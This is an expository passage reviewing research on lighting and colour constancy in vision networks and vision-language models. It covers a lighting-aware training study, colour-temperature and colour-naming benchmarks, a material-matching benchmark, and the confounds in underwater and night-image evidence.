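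### Training a model to represent the light

Most training for robustness treats light as a nuisance. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, instead trained a network to keep track of it. They used pictures from 102,197 positions in a virtual house, each rendered under ten lighting conditions. One part of the network's output learned to give nearby views similar features. Another part, an eighth of the total, learned to give similar features to pictures with the same lighting. The network minimised the sum of both errors:

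total loss = content loss + α × lighting loss

The weight α was 1 in the main experiments. The researchers compared this network with one that had the same design and amount of training but used only the content loss. For classification, they froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on their features. ExDark is a collection of low-light photographs. All figures are percentages except those in the last row, which are average precision (AP).

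| Test | Content loss only | Content and lighting |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, objects | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| ExDark, objects | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| ExDark, type of lighting | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| Pascal VOC, detection | 48.6 | 48.9 |

Representing the light beat plain invariance only slightly. The gain of 1.5 points on ImageNet is larger than the variation between the three training runs, but the gain on photographs of objects in the dark, where tracking the light should help most, is not. On those photographs, the content features scored higher without the lighting features, at 29.9%. Both networks learned from a small set of rendered rooms, which explains their low ImageNet scores, so the advantage may not hold with training on a larger scale.

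When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rendered lights with simple edits of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma, the gains shrank to about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. Such edits can't reproduce how light interacts with the shapes and materials in a room.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the features at several depths of each network. With the content loss alone, accuracy at identifying the lighting rose through the first three blocks and then fell by nearly half in the last one. The lighting-aware network kept more of this information. Ordinary contrastive training evidently doesn't remove information about the lighting in the early layers, so the middle layers could use it. But a network can represent the lighting without using it to correct surface colours, and none of these tests required it to judge a surface's colour.

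### Vision-language models

A researcher can ask a vision-language model about a colour directly, which seems to make testing easier, but the model can often answer from general knowledge. If it says that a wall in orange light is white, it may have discounted the light, or it may be relying on the knowledge that most walls are white.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on questions about colour, size and shape, mostly using real photographs and videos. Average accuracy was 59% for colour constancy and 72% for shape constancy, which means recognising that an object keeps its shape when seen from a new angle. Accuracy on colour rose by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in model size, but size explained only a tenth of the variation between models. The scores don't show whether the models have real constancy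 or only reflect patterns in their training data, a question Sun and colleagues also raise.

Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, used colour charts and patches to avoid familiar objects. In one task, the models estimated the light's colour temperature from a chart rendered under nine lights, from an orange 2,700 K to a blue 10,000 K. The researchers repeated the task with random patches instead of the standard chart, which models have probably seen many times in training. The table gives the average error in kelvins for five of the eight models.

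| Model | Standard chart | Random patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 715 | 1,417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 978 | 752 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,056 | 1,793 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 1,358 | 2,189 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 1,922 | 1,922 |

The last model answered 5,500 K for every chart, so its error of 1,922 K is what a model would get without using the picture. Claude Opus 4.7 clearly beat this figure on random patches, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely did. At least some models can therefore estimate the light's colour temperature without a familiar chart, which is the first step in discounting the light. Part of the error may come from difficulty expressing a colour in kelvins, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always picked the correctly balanced chart from a pair.

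In another task, the models named eight colour patches under five lights. They gave the same name to a patch 68% to 85% of the time, but these scores can overstate colour constancy. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78% partly because it called nearly every warm-toned patch brown. When Yue and colleagues counted only patches that a model named correctly in neutral light, seven of the eight models tied at 73%, based on two or three patches each.

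Each picture in this task also seems to show a patch without any surroundings, so neither a person nor a model could separate the surface colour from the light. If a model gives the patch the same name when the light changes, that can't be evidence that it discounts the light.

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) compared 12 open models with people on glossiness and metallic appearance rather than colour. Each had to choose which of two rendered objects had the same material as a third. When the light changed, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9% of the time, while people were right 77.3% of the time. When the shape changed, the model scored 74.1% and people scored 83.1%.

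This is good evidence that a current model can match materials across lights, because a habit of answering "same" doesn't help in choosing between two objects. The model did show that habit when the researchers asked directly whether pairs with different material properties were the same material. Among the pairs that it judged to differ in both gloss and metallic appearance, it called 39.5% the same material, compared with 14% for people. In a yes-or-no test of constancy, a reluctance to report differences could therefore look like tolerance of changes in light. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also caution that similar behaviour need not come from a similar mechanism.

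A convincing test of colour constancy would combine the strengths of these studies. It would show the model two objects of the same shape but different colours in a full scene, under lights that vary in colour, and ask it to pick the one that matches a reference. It would also include scenes in which only the background's light changes, as Flachot and colleagues did.

### What underwater and night images add

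Success under water or at night is weak evidence that a model tolerates changes of colour, because so much else changes too. Seabed detectors did best in blue water, but that water was often clearer. They may also have done well because they had trained on blue pictures, because they recognised sea urchins and starfish by their distinctive shapes, or because they discounted the tint.

Failure is just as ambiguous, because a model that confuses two colours may be ignoring colour, or the picture may no longer contain enough colour information to tell them apart. Suppose two tags on a seabed instrument differ by 0.50 in the red channel and not at all in green or blue. At five metres, the difference shrinks to 0.16 in the clear ocean water of the earlier example and to 0.07 in the coastal water, and haze and sensor noise could easily hide it.

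At night, noise does similar damage. A detector may find fewer people after dark because noise hides their outlines, and it can still find people from outlines alone, so neither result shows how it handles colour. Infrared pictures have no colour, so a classifier that recognises a deer in one can manage without colour but may still use it by day. DarkQA's questions about object colours come closer to a real test, but the simulated noise tinted the pictures as well as hiding detail.

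Researchers could separate these effects by changing only the tint, keeping the haze, noise and scene fixed, and asking the model about objects that differ only in colour. They would also need to check that the colours are still distinguishable in the pixel values, because otherwise a wrong answer could be due to the water or darkness rather than the model.
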